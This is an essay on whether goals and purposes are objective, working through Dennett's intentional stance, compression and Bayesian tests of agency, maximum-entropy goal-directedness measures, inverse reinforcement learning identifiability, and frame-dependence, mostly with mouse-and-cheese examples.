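Dennett's view is milder than ordinary realism because it allows two conflicting descriptions of a person to be equally good. Suppose Brown and Jones each make 100 yes-or-no predictions about what Ella will do, based on different ideas of what she wants. They agree on 90 predictions, of which 85 are right. They disagree on the other 10, and each is right on five of those. Both have a success rate of 90 per cent, and if there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can improve by learning from the other. Dennett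 holds that no further fact settles which of them has described Ella's real desires. A neuroscientist might predict her behaviour better than either, but would be using the physical or design stance.

This makes goals depend partly on which description we choose, but not every description is acceptable. If a third person's predictions about Ella were no better than guesses, that person would be wrong about her.

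### A mouse that makes twenty choices

Suppose a mouse comes to a fork 20 times. Each time, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to put cheese on the left or the right. The mouse goes toward the cheese 19 times. How many bits does it take to send the mouse's choices to someone who already knows where the cheese was?

With an efficient code, an event that a model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. A model on which the mouse chooses at random gives each choice a probability of 0.5, so the record takes

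20 × 1 = 20 bits

A model on which the mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.95 takes

19 × 0.074 + 1 × 4.32 ≈ 5.7 bits

The goal model saves about 14.3 bits, but the sender also has to say what the model is. If that takes fewer than 14.3 bits, the goal hypothesis gives the shorter description overall. For instance, if the sender and receiver have agreed on a list of 64 possible goals and 16 levels of reliability, it takes 6 bits to specify the goal and 4 to specify the reliability. The total is then 15.7 bits, which is still less than 20. (A different list could make the same goal cheaper or more expensive to state.)

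The mouse would have failed this test if it had gone toward the cheese only 10 times, because the same goal model would have needed about 44 bits. It would also have failed if the record had been too short. With only four choices, all toward the cheese, the goal model would have saved just 3.7 bits, less than the 10 bits needed to state it.

But predicting better than random choice is weak evidence that the mouse has a goal, because a model without a goal, in which the mouse turns toward the stronger smell, would also predict 19 of the 20 choices. The experimenter could distinguish the goal model from the smell model by putting up a barrier that makes the mouse turn away from the smell to reach the cheese.

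### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with reflexes. They describe a system as a "device" by giving a rule that leads from its inputs to its outputs, and as an "agent" by giving the goal that its outputs serve. Either kind of description can apply to the same system. If both start with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

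where *A* is the probability that the agent descriptions together assign to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the probability that the device descriptions assign to it. Each is a weighted average, and simpler descriptions can have more weight.

A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat the room if it is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues also consider the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that picks a move from the current board position without looking ahead. A full description of how it does this would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. So a system can count as an agent on this test even if it never plans.

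The researchers tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended only on what was in front of the triangle and its last move. In the agent descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
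| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | Agent, if the model lets goals change | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle that wasted 30 steps still counted as an agent because its balloon was hard to reach. The triangle that switched goals would have counted as a device if the model had required it to keep a single goal. Allowing goals to change helps in modelling people, who often give up one aim for another.

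Random movement was classed as a device only because the device descriptions were shorter than the agent descriptions, at about 204 bits against 208. Listing 100 moves, with four possible at each step, takes 200 bits, so neither kind of description captured a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

In another trial, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The device description, in which the triangle follows a simple reflex, explained its path much better than a search for balloons did. The triangle could also be described as wanting to avoid walls, but the method never tested that goal because the researchers had included only the four balloons as goals.

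Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. They also call their definition of agency "relative" in their paper's title. But two observers who start with the same descriptions and weights will get the same probability from the same behaviour.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure of how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. The goal is expressed as a utility function *U*, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred outcomes.

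A goal doesn't determine behaviour by itself, since a system can pursue it well or badly. So for each average level of success, the researchers take the model whose choices are as random as possible while still achieving that level. Such a model has maximum entropy and assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its success. They then find which of these models best predicts the system's actual choices, and compare it with guessing at random:

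MEG(*U*) = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *d* is a choice, *s* is what the choice can depend on, *n* is the number of options, and *q* is one of the maximum entropy models. The sum covers all the choices, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse makes one choice between left and right, and goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The best model also gives this a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms,

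0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log ½ ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. This equals 1 bit, and the previous score equals about 0.28 bits. A mouse that goes toward the cheese with probability 0.95 scores about 0.71 bits per choice, or 14.3 bits over 20 choices. This is the saving from the earlier calculation, before subtracting the bits needed to state the goal.

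The score doesn't change if we double all the utilities, which is sensible because only the preferences matter. It also doesn't change if we reverse their signs. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, since we can predict its choices perfectly from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues say that a minus sign could mark such cases, but leave it out for simplicity.

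They also prove that a system has no goal-directedness toward anything it can't affect. A cock may crow reliably at dawn, but crowing has no effect on the sunrise. Crowing and silence serve the goal of making the sun rise equally well, so the maximum entropy model assigns them equal probability. Its predictions are then no better than guessing, and the score is zero.

The measure also partly addresses an earlier difficulty with Flint's definition, which didn't specify how small a target has to be. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region of a simulated grid from one square to four. The score of the best possible behaviour fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. A roulette ball scores zero for landing in a pocket, because it will land in one however it moves.

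However, the measure compares goals only with random choice. If we treat the direction of a marble in a bowl as a choice between left and right, the goal of reaching the bottom predicts every move, so the marble gets the highest possible score. A high score therefore shows that a goal predicts the behaviour well, but not that we need a goal to predict it. Orseau and colleagues' method can avoid this problem by including a simple physical rule among the rival descriptions.

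It also covers only the circumstances in which the system acts. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a rock that happens to be the best size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock wouldn't grow to fit. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's circumstances in this way might separate its true goals from spurious ones.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

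Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measures of this kind give strange results in some simple cases.

In one case, the mouse is in a maze that contains no cheese. No route leads to cheese, so all routes are equally good, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that any behaviour counts as directed toward cheese. They concede in a footnote that the score is zero, but point out that zero is the highest score possible in this maze. That doesn't make the mouse goal-directed, just as runners who all stay at the starting line haven't run any distance, even though they tie for the greatest.

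The case reveals a different problem, because the mouse may really be searching for cheese and, like Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, have a goal that the measure doesn't detect. An experimenter could put cheese in the maze on other days and see whether the mouse finds it. But that would show what the mouse wants on those days, and we would have to assume that it wants the same thing when the maze is empty.

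Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so it has only one option. A random guess predicts that option with certainty, just as any model does, so the score is zero. They accept that MacDermott and colleagues may already have dealt with this case.

In the last case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse will end up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on what it means to affect the utility function, since the mouse does choose its route. But the formula gives zero under either meaning, because the maximum entropy model picks a route at random when all routes have the same utility. If some routes are shorter, the mouse could score above zero for a different goal, reaching the black hole quickly.

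So the measure already handles these three cases as well as a measure of behaviour can. But the mouse could still want to reach the black hole. A person falling off a cliff may or may not want to hit the ground, and the fall looks the same either way. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there isn't one.

Rajcic and Søgaard's stronger objection is the familiar one that many goals fit the same behaviour. If the maze always contains the same piece of cheese, the goals of getting that piece, getting any cheese and getting any food all predict the same behaviour, so they get the same score.

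A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues makes the difficulty more precise. If the mouse's choices affect whether it eats the cheese only by affecting whether it reaches the cheese, then the mouse scores at least as high for goals about reaching the cheese as for goals about eating it. This is true even if the mouse would have no interest in cheese that it couldn't eat. The researchers see this as an advantage, because it means that we don't have to look far into the future to find evidence of a goal.

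Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If both want the cheese, one might move away from it to mislead the other, which would look like a mistake in a model that treats the other mouse as part of the environment. A better model has to include what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. This limits what anyone can measure, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals. Nobody can calculate perfect play in chess, but we can still tell that both players are trying to win.

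They conclude that such a measure shows only how a system relates to the model used to describe it. The measure does depend on the model, because someone has to decide which variables are choices and which outcomes could be goals. But after that decision, the mouse's behaviour determines the score.

### Consistent beliefs instead of good predictions

We could explain why a mouse searches an empty maze if we could say that it believes there is cheese there. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, offer a way to attribute such beliefs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical problem in which someone has to act well without seeing the full situation.) Biehl and Virgo ask whether a system's inner workings are consistent with its having beliefs and a goal, rather than whether goals help us predict the system.

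An interpretation matches each inner state of the system with a belief, in the form of a set of probabilities. It has to meet two conditions:

- When the system receives an input and changes state, the new state must match the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the old one.
- The system's action in each state must be the best one for its goal, given the matching belief.

A machine adds one to a count whenever its sensor detects cheese on the left, and subtracts one whenever it detects cheese on the right. The machine points left if the count is zero or more, and right otherwise. We could say that it wants to point at the cheese and believes that its sensor is right three times out of four. Each detection on the left should then triple the odds that the cheese is on the left.

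| Count | Odds that the cheese is on the left | Where the machine points |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 to 3 | Right |
| 0 | Even | Left (either is equally good) |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | Left |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | Left |

This interpretation is consistent. Interpreting a count of 2 as odds of 2 to 1 would be inconsistent, because another signal from the left should make the machine more confident, not less.

The interpretation doesn't require any cheese to exist. Biehl and Virgo point out that a system's beliefs can be consistent without being correct, so the machine can be looking for cheese in an empty room. The same could be true of a salmon whose home stream has dried up, or an explorer looking for the fountain of youth.

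But the conditions are strict. Beliefs must follow Bayes' rule exactly, and every action must be the best available, so a real mouse that reasons approximately and sometimes makes mistakes would probably not meet them. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these assumptions for precision, not realism. The investigator must also know the system's internal workings, which Dennett's approach doesn't require.

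More than one interpretation can be consistent. We could say that the machine thinks its sensor is right four times out of five, so that a count of 2 means odds of 16 to 1. We could even say that it wants to point *away* from the cheese and believes that its sensor usually indicates the wrong side. It would then take a signal from the left as evidence that the cheese was on the right, and point left to avoid it. We could not work out which interpretation was right from any observation of this machine, because they all describe the same states and movements.

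In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) regard this variety as a strength. They think of an interpretation as a perspective an observer can choose, and see no reason to expect only one. Their version starts from how a system would respond to any series of inputs. It attributes to the system a picture of its surroundings and an idea of success, and requires the system's behaviour to give the best chance of succeeding at least once.

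McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always interpret an ideal agent as updating its beliefs on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded. For example, someone on an island might keep sending distress signals without knowing whether anyone has received one. Another signal matters only if the earlier ones failed, so the person should choose what to do next as if they had.

They also prove that every system has at least one interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, we can say that a stone believes it will succeed whatever it does, which makes all its actions equally good. A more demanding interpretation would fit only one way of behaving, but requiring this doesn't separate mice from stones either. A system has such an interpretation exactly when its behaviour is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance. If choosing at random is the best a system can do, the options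 it chooses between must be equally good, so always choosing the same one would be just as good.

Consistency alone therefore can't define purpose. One possible extra condition is Dennett's requirement that attributing a goal should improve our predictions, since assuming that a stone believes it will succeed regardless doesn't help us predict anything.

### A predictor that needs no goals

Dennett discusses an objection he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who could calculate the movements of every particle on Earth could predict tomorrow's share prices without thinking of anyone as buying or selling. If goals are only an aid to prediction, these Martians would have no reason to say that people have goals. Purpose would then depend on the limits of the observer, much as the sceptic of 2010 maintained.

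The mouse's 20 choices show why this objection is strong. If the mouse's brain is deterministic, a Martian with a complete description of it could predict every choice, including the mistake. The Martian would need no further bits, so knowing that the mouse's goal is to reach cheese would save none.

Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares by telephone, and predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. They could still fail to see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

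He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating what will happen at every junction. To a Martian who didn't think in terms of beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic. Dennett adds that Martians who place bets and form theories must already think of themselves in those terms, so they could hardly lack the concepts.

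The Martians might answer that they could calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved differently, but this would only produce a longer list of movements. To describe briefly what those movements had in common, they would need a category like "ordering 500 shares".

Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It consists of a grid of squares, each on or off. At each step, a square is on if exactly three of its eight neighbours were on, stays as it was if exactly two were, and is otherwise off. This rule is enough to predict everything that will happen on the grid. Yet some arrangement of squares would work as a computer that could play chess. Someone who knew this could predict what the squares would do by working out White's best move, instead of applying the rule to trillions of squares hundreds of thousands of times. The computer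 would still be playing chess even if an observer could apply the rule instantly.

Orseau and colleagues also point out that if computing time is unlimited, a device description can include a general planning program and a goal for it. Mathematically, describing a system as an agent then shortens the description by at most roughly the length of the planning program. So a predictor with unlimited computing power could always avoid describing the mouse as an agent. But if its shortest description of the mouse's behaviour were a planning program and the goal of reaching cheese, that description would still include the goal.

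This answers the charge that goals exist only for observers with limited minds, but it doesn't show which patterns are purposes. Countless arrangements of water molecules would bring a river to the same sea, and a Martian who tracked only molecules would miss that pattern too. But "water runs downhill" is a short description of the river that mentions no goal, and it predicts better than "the river wants to reach the sea". The second description wouldn't lead anyone to expect the water to collect in a hollow and stay there. A cat that goes round a fence, waits under a tree and then tries an open window is much harder to describe briefly without mentioning the bird.

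## Does everything have a goal under some description?

A river may be easier to describe without a goal, but we can always invent one that fits. We can say that its goal is to follow exactly the course it does follow, and every bend then serves that goal perfectly. We can do the same for a stone or a stopped clock, so some people conclude that everything has a goal and that the word "goal" distinguishes nothing.

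### A goal made to measure

Let *b* be everything a system does over some period, and let *h* be any series of things it might have done. Define a utility function by

*U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *b*, and 0 otherwise

The system's actual behaviour scores 1, the highest possible score, so the system maximises *U*. The proof uses no facts about the system, so it applies to every system.

An even shorter proof sets *U*(*h*) to 0 for every *h*. All behaviour is then equally good, so whatever a system does is the best it could do. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that this description never makes a false prediction, but only because it rules out no behaviour.

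These proofs refute any definition that gives a system a purpose whenever its behaviour maximises some utility function. They don't refute definitions that also require, for example, a signal that guides the behaviour or a history of selection. *Defining optimization*, an online introduction to attempts to define optimising systems, doesn't treat goals tailored to fit a system's behaviour as a serious threat, but says that a good definition has to deal with them.

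The proofs also bear on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the average value of some utility function. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that this kind of consistency doesn't imply that a system is pursuing a goal. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* summarises his reasoning as the claim that all behaviour maximises some utility function, though not all of it is goal-directed. The essay describes this argument as technically sound, but argues that it misses a connection between consistency and goals.

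Requiring preferences to be consistent limits behaviour only if we first limit what the preferences can be about. Suppose someone swaps tea for coffee, coffee for cocoa and cocoa for tea, and pays a penny each time. They end up with the tea they started with and three pence less. If they prefer having more money, no utility function about drinks and money alone can justify the swaps. But a utility function about actions can justify them if it gives 1 to making exactly those swaps and 0 to doing anything else.

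MacDermott and colleagues avoid goals tailored to whatever a system does by allowing the goal to leave out the system's own actions. Suppose a mouse can see which side of a fork has cheese. It could go toward the cheese, go away from it, always go left or always go right. If the goal can depend on which way the mouse turns, we can make up a goal that fits each of these habits. If the goal can depend only on whether the mouse gets cheese, only going toward the cheese and going away from it fit a goal other than indifference. Always going left or always going right gets the cheese about half the time, so neither habit is the best way to get cheese or to avoid it.

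Leaving actions out of the goal gives the test some content, but somebody still has to choose which outcomes to consider. A mouse that always goes left may prefer the left side because it is warmer. And if the mouse leaves footprints, leaving out its actions rules nothing out, because a goal about footprints can specify every turn.

Jørgensen and colleagues add a different requirement, that a non-trivial agent would change how it acts if some other part of the situation worked differently. A thermostat would fail if it kept making a cold room colder after someone connected it to a cooler, much as it failed Dickinson's second test.

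### Does simplicity help?

Goals made up to fit a particular record of behavior also tend to be long. A goal that lists a mouse's 20 left-or-right choices takes 20 bits to state, as many as the record it is meant to explain. The goal of reaching cheese saved a few bits in the earlier calculation. We could therefore accept only goals that shorten the description of the behavior.

But the length of a description depends on the language. Someone could invent a language with a one-letter word for exactly those 20 turns and no word for cheese. In that language, the goal of making those 20 turns would have a shorter description than the goal of reaching the cheese.

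There is a theorem that limits how much the language matters. Let *K*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces a record *x* in a programming language A, and suppose that languages A and B are both universal, meaning that each can express any computation. Someone can then write a translator in A that runs programs written in B. Putting this translator in front of the shortest program in B gives a program in A, so

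*K*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ≤ *K*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) + *c*

where *c* is the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction. The two lengths therefore differ by at most the longer of the two translators, however long the record is.

This is little help when the record is short. Suppose each translator takes 1,000 bits. Changing the language can then shift a comparison between two descriptions by up to 2,000 bits, but no description of the mouse's 20 choices can save more than 20 bits. If the mouse keeps choosing cheese 95 per cent of the time, the goal description saves about 0.71 more bits with each choice. After about 2,800 choices, the saving is large enough that switching between these two languages can't make the goal description longer than a bare list of turns.

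A third language might need a much longer translator, with no limit on its length. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note that one could choose a language in which the single character "0" stands for any explanation one likes. Excluding such languages requires a standard for which languages are reasonable, and they describe finding one as a long-standing open problem.

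More evidence doesn't help us choose between two goals while they make the same predictions. "The mouse wants cheese" and "the mouse wants cheese until the year 2100 and soap after that" will fit equally well until 2100. Choosing the shorter description doesn't settle the question, because which one is shorter depends on the language. The same is true of "gravity attracts" and "gravity attracts until 2100", so if this makes purpose arbitrary, it makes every scientific law arbitrary too.

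### Wanting the opposite and failing

Armstrong and Mindermann found a problem that is more specific to goals. People make mistakes, so to infer what someone wants from what they do, we also need to know how well they pursue it. The paper represents this by a "planner", a rule *p* that turns any reward function *R* (a utility function for situations and actions) into behaviour *π*:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

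An investigator who knows *π* completely still has to find both *p* and *R*. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and having to say what they are. For a mouse that usually heads for cheese, all of these explanations fit:

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To get cheese | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
| To avoid cheese | By doing the opposite of what the first planner would do for that goal |
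| Nothing in particular | By making these turns whatever it wants |
| To make exactly these turns | By taking the best option |
| To avoid making exactly these turns | By taking the worst option |

Watching the mouse in more mazes won't help, because the explanations can cover its behaviour in every maze.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. If an explanation fits, applying its planner to its reward function generates the mouse's behaviour, so the shortest description of the behaviour is hardly longer than the simplest explanation. We can construct any of the last three explanations from the behaviour with a short extra instruction, so they are almost as short as the simplest one. The second explanation is about as short as the first, because it only reverses the reward function and the planner's response to it.

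Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove it, that an explanation people would accept as reasonable is longer. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include its exact strength in each case. Since people often agree about what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which they didn't learn from observation.

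Some of these assumptions may just be part of what "goal" means. If a goal is something a system tends to bring about, a mouse that reliably reaches cheese can't have the goal of avoiding it. A Martian could apply that rule, but a smoker who says they want to quit and then lights a cigarette is a harder case. They may want to quit but lack the will, or they may want to smoke but not admit it.

The result also concerns only behaviour. Suppose an investigator opens a chess computer and finds that it lists the possible moves, scores the resulting positions and plays the highest-scoring move. That would be a good reason to reject the explanation that it would make these moves whatever its goal, though nobody can yet examine a smoker's brain so easily.

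### Many starts and one end

A different argument comes from physics. Goal-directed systems seem to reach the same end from many starting points. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that only part of the world can do this, and that an observer has to choose which part.

The basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the present is enough to work out the past. Two different states of the whole world can't lead to the same later state, because nobody could then tell from the later state which of the two it came from.

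A part of the world can still reach the same end state from many starting states. In a small example, a system and its surroundings each have four possible states, numbered 0 to 3, and the only law is that they swap numbers. If the surroundings start at 0, one swap leaves the system at 0, whatever its starting number.

| System and surroundings before | System and surroundings after |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
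| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 |

Someone who watches only the system sees it reach 0 from every starting point, while someone who also watches the surroundings sees four different starts lead to four different ends. If the four starts are equally likely, the system's entropy falls from 2 bits to 0 and that of the surroundings rises from 0 to 2, so the total stays at 2 bits.

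The system can't keep doing this with the same surroundings. If the surroundings end up at 3 and something then knocks the system to 1, the next swap takes the system to 3 instead of 0. To return to 0, it needs new surroundings in state 0. In Samengo's terms, such a system has to take in order and get rid of disorder, as an animal does when it eats sugar and gives off heat and carbon dioxide.

Samengo's main example is a gas in two connected chambers. A demon lets molecules pass through a door from right to left but not back, and remembers where each one was. The gas always ends up on the left, so an observer who ignores the demon could describe the gas as having the goal of shrinking. If the observer includes the demon's memory, the total entropy stays the same and the gas no longer appears to have a goal.

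Samengo concludes that agents exist only for an observer who draws the boundary in the right place. But the same reasoning applies to much more than goals. Hot tea, for example, cools to room temperature from many starting temperatures, even though a complete description of every molecule in the tea and the room would keep all those starts distinct. An observer chooses to measure the tea instead of the whole room, but that choice doesn't affect whether the tea cools.

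Samengo also holds that any system whose entropy falls has a goal, which is too broad. By this definition, a pond that freezes has the goal of freezing. Samengo acknowledges that seeing purpose everywhere leads to poor predictions. For example, someone who thought the gas had the goal of shrinking would predict its behavior wrongly whenever the demon stopped working.

### Does depending on a frame make purpose arbitrary?

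Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that each of their four conditions for agency depends on a choice someone makes before assessing a system, such as where its boundary lies or what counts as a goal. These choices make up the frame.

| Condition | What someone has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | Where the system ends | A person holding a stick, counted with or without the stick |
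| It is the source of its actions | Which variables to include in a causal model | A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it |
| It has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A rock whose "goal" is to convince everyone that it is a rock |
| It adapts | Which changes count as adapting | A machine that responds to its input, but always responds to the same input in the same way |

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on commitments whose choice is "arbitrary". Someone does have to make these choices, but that doesn't make the answer arbitrary in any damaging sense.

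Velocity also depends on a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. But there is an exact rule for converting one into the other:

velocity relative to ground = velocity relative to train + velocity of train

If another passenger walks backward at 1 metre per second, the two velocities are 1 and −1 relative to the train, or 31 and 29 relative to the ground. Both frames give a difference of 2. (Near the speed of light, the rule for converting between frames is more complicated but just as exact.) Neither frame is the correct one, but it is still wrong to say that the first passenger is moving backward relative to the train.

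Some rules of this kind exist for goals. Doubling all of a system's utilities, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change what it should do. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars.

Another rule connects descriptions that look quite different. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, discuss a change called potential shaping. If we ignore any discount for delay, it replaces the reward *R* for moving from *s* to *s*′ by

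*R*′ = *R* + *Φ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)

where *Φ* gives each place a number. Suppose a hiker gets 10 for reaching a hut. We set *Φ* to 4 at a bridge on the way and to 0 everywhere else. The hiker now gains 4 on reaching the bridge but loses 4 on leaving it, so every route to the hut is still worth 10. The new description seems to give the hiker a second goal, but it recommends exactly the same routes.

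*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines a common model of behaviour in which better options are more likely to be chosen, but never certain to be. It shows that, in this model, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour only if any differences between them come from potential shaping or from moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average, as when a lottery offers fewer but larger prizes. If we also know how the environment works, we know exactly which differences between goals don't affect behaviour in this model.

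Jørgensen and colleagues propose that when the boundary of a system is redrawn, a simpler description is valid only if it preserves the effects of interventions. Changing something in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the summary. They consider a learning program in which one part chooses actions that a second part will rate highly, and the second part tries to predict the rewards that actions bring. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but the whole program seems to. The rule would make it possible to check whether a goal attributed to the whole program is consistent with the goals of its parts.

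The rules no longer apply when we don't know a system's beliefs. McGregor and colleagues point out that different accounts of what the same system wants and believes can be "of very different character", with no simple rule connecting them.

The third choice in the table, what makes a goal meaningful, also has no conversion rule. People who draw different boundaries around a person with a stick are describing different systems and can both be right, whereas people who disagree about whether the rock has a meaningful goal are using different definitions of "goal". Abel and colleagues say they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a principle for choosing one, but that doesn't show that every definition of "goal" is equally good.

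### Cheese, this cheese or food

Even with an agreed boundary and definition, it can be hard to say exactly what a system's goal is. The mouse may want this cheese, any cheese or any food, and Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether it might even want to keep others from eating the cheese. We can always make the goal more specific by adding another condition. Partly for this reason, they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

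But experiments could answer many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions. They ask, for example, whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one. If it loses interest after the swap, it probably wanted the original piece. If it goes to other cheeses but not to bread, "food" is too broad a description of its goal. They also imagine a mouse that looks for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. An experimenter could test this by offering it a yellow sponge.

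Amin and Singh studied how much such interventions can reveal. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square, *x*. It might care only about *x*, or it might also care a little about another square, *y*, and pass through it when doing so doesn't make the route to *x* longer. Moving the walls can distinguish between these explanations. In one maze, the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away. This shows that it cares about *y* and gives some idea of how much.

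An experimenter who can change the surroundings in any way can use a more exact method. After finding the best and worst squares, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between *y* for certain and a gamble between those two. If the agent takes the gamble, the experimenter makes the odds worse, and otherwise makes them better. Each choice halves the range of possible values for *y*, so ten choices narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. One maze can contain a separate gamble for every square, so even a large maze needs few experiments.

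A single maze is much less informative. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. The best single-maze method still misjudged at least one square by more than 5 on average.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites other researchers who showed that watching experts act under different conditions can sometimes identify their rewards up to an added constant. None of these results can rule out indifference, since an indifferent agent might happen to behave like one that cares. Amin and Singh also assume that the agent always makes the best choice, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't get from observation.

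Arghal and colleagues doubt that assumptions this strong hold for language models, but their study shows that an intervention can still be informative. They gave their model grids with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one route. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in matching grids without a key. If the model had been pursuing only the goal, it would have had no reason to prefer the route with the key.

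Some distinctions are too fine for any experiment on a mouse to detect. McGregor and colleagues mention the difference between believing that a jar contains seven biscuits and believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. A person could have the first belief without the second, but for a mouse there may be no such difference. In that case, no English description of the mouse's goal would be exact, although experiments could still show that it wanted cheese rather than soap. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice, as long as researchers are open about their assumptions.

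### A crossword with two solutions

Dennett argues that rival interpretations will usually disappear as evidence accumulates. In letters to Rosenberg, quoted by Ammann, he imagines a crossword with two different solutions and nothing to settle which is correct. Even a small one is very hard to make, because each letter has to fit two words in both solutions. Finding two equally good ways to translate everything people have ever said would be far harder. Dennett concludes that if you find one reasonable way to decode a message, you have almost certainly found the only one.

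A standard calculation supports this for simple codes. A code that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so specifying one takes about 88 bits. Because English is partly predictable, each letter of a coded message provides about 3.2 bits of evidence about the key. After about 28 letters, only one key is likely to produce sensible English.

In the same way, an explanation that fits a mouse's behaviour in one maze may fail in the next, and few are likely to work for a hundred mazes. Two accounts of what Ella wants could still be equally good, as Dennett claimed earlier, but the crossword argument suggests that such ties are rare.

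A commenter on Ammann's essay objected that words often have several meanings, and that context doesn't always show which one a speaker intended. A politician's remark, for instance, may mean one thing to most listeners and another to a few supporters. Ammann agreed, and had already noted in the essay that language can be useful without being perfectly reliable.

More seriously, the argument doesn't apply to every code. If the key is as long as the message, with a separate random shift for each letter, one key will decode the same six letters as "attack" and another as "defend". No amount of coded text will show which is right.

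Armstrong and Mindermann's planner is like this kind of key. If we allow a mouse to be incompetent in any way, we can find a planner that makes its behaviour fit any goal, however much of that behaviour we observe. If we assume that the mouse usually acts in ways that would get it what it wants, we can rule out most of those planners, and each new maze can rule out more goals.

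## Does a blurred boundary or a human habit of seeing purpose make the line arbitrary?

Even if experiments can show that a mouse wants cheese, it is hard to say where wanting stops among simpler things. Imagine a long row of objects, each only slightly different from the one before. The row starts with a stone, passes through a thermostat and a bacterium, and ends with a person. It suggests an argument with three premises:

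1. The stone has no purpose of its own.
2. Small changes lead all the way from the stone to the person.
3. No single small change can give a purpose to a thing that had none.

Together these imply that the person has no purpose either. Anyone who thinks people do have purposes seems forced to draw a line somewhere in the row, and could just as well have drawn it one place further along.

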